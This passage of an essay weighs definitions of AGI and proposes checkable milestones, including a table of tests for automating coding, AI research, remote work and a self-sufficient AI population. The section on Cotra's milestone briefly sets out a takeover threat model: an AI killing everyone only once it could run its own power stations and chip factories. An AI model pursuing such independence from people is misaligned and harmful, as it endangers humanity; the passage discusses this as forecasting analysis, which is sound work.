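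Todd also avoids calling today's systems AGI because people who hear that AGI is already here, and see that life hasn't changed much, may stop listening to warnings about more capable systems. This is a reasonable concern about how to use the word, but it isn't evidence about what Astra can do.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the Bay Area as a driving destination. It is clear enough from far away, but people start to disagree about it as they arrive. A driver leaving Chicago, about 2,000 miles away, can take the same road west whether the passengers want Berkeley or Palo Alto, which are about 40 miles apart, and they don't have to choose until near the end. On this account, "AGI" was a perfectly good term when AI could do little besides play chess, and the arguments about Astra are what we should expect when AI is close to AGI.

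The comparison explains why a vague term was useful for so long, but definitions of AGI differ more than it suggests. Systems had passed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's threshold by 2023, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AGI, by the survey's definition, in 2050 if it came this century. Unlike a car, an AI system can also be at different distances from the destination in different skills. Astra is past it in mathematics and still some way short of it in managing a long project, so "nearly there" doesn't describe it very well.

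### Are narrower milestones easier to check?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grants that existing systems are "pretty general and pretty intelligent" and says the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". Cotra would rather forecast a self-sufficient AI population, which could carry on without people, than argue about the term.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because it is a step towards one of the worst outcomes, an AI killing everyone. An AI that did this before it could maintain its own power stations and chip factories would destroy itself too. The milestone also reveals disagreements that the term "AGI" hides. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years, and expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that absurd.

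Todd lists several other candidates, including AI that can automate coding, AI research or most important remote work. The table lists possible ways to check some of these milestones, and what would still be open to argument.

| Milestone | A possible check | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Have people stop writing and correcting code at one company for three months | Whether deciding what to build is part of coding |
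| Automating AI research | Compare how much progress slows without the AI and without the researchers | How to measure progress, and how long to wait |
| Doing most important remote work | Place AI systems and new employees in similar jobs | Which jobs are important, and how many are "most" |
| A self-sufficient AI population | Run a chip factory or power station with nobody on site | Whether the AI could handle repairs that come up only after years |

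Coding is the easiest to check, because it has a fairly clear boundary and companies already keep records of who wrote and approved each change. The company would also notice quickly if its software stopped working. But outsiders would have to rely on the company's account unless it let an auditor watch the trial.

A milestone with a narrower subject can still have an unclear threshold. One of the AI Futures Project's milestones, which Todd quotes, is an AI researcher that is ahead of the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. If the best researcher works four times as fast as the median one, the gap is three times the median's speed. Adding twice that gap to the best researcher's speed puts the AI at ten times the median's speed. But if the gap is treated as a ratio of four, applying it twice puts the AI at 64 times the median's speed. Nobody can say which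 figure is right until the milestone has a unit of research ability.

Self-sufficiency is the hardest of the four to check, since nobody can remove every human to see what happens. Testers could leave one power station to AI systems and robots for a month, but even if it ran smoothly, it might still need people for an overhaul every few years, and it would depend on factories elsewhere for spare parts. A better measure might be the number of hours people work to produce each new data centre, including those worked in the mines, chip factories and power stations that supply it. If that fell from a million hours to a thousand, AI would clearly be taking over the work. Testers would still have to find out what people were doing in the remaining thousand hours, because people might spend a few of them on a repair that no robot could make.
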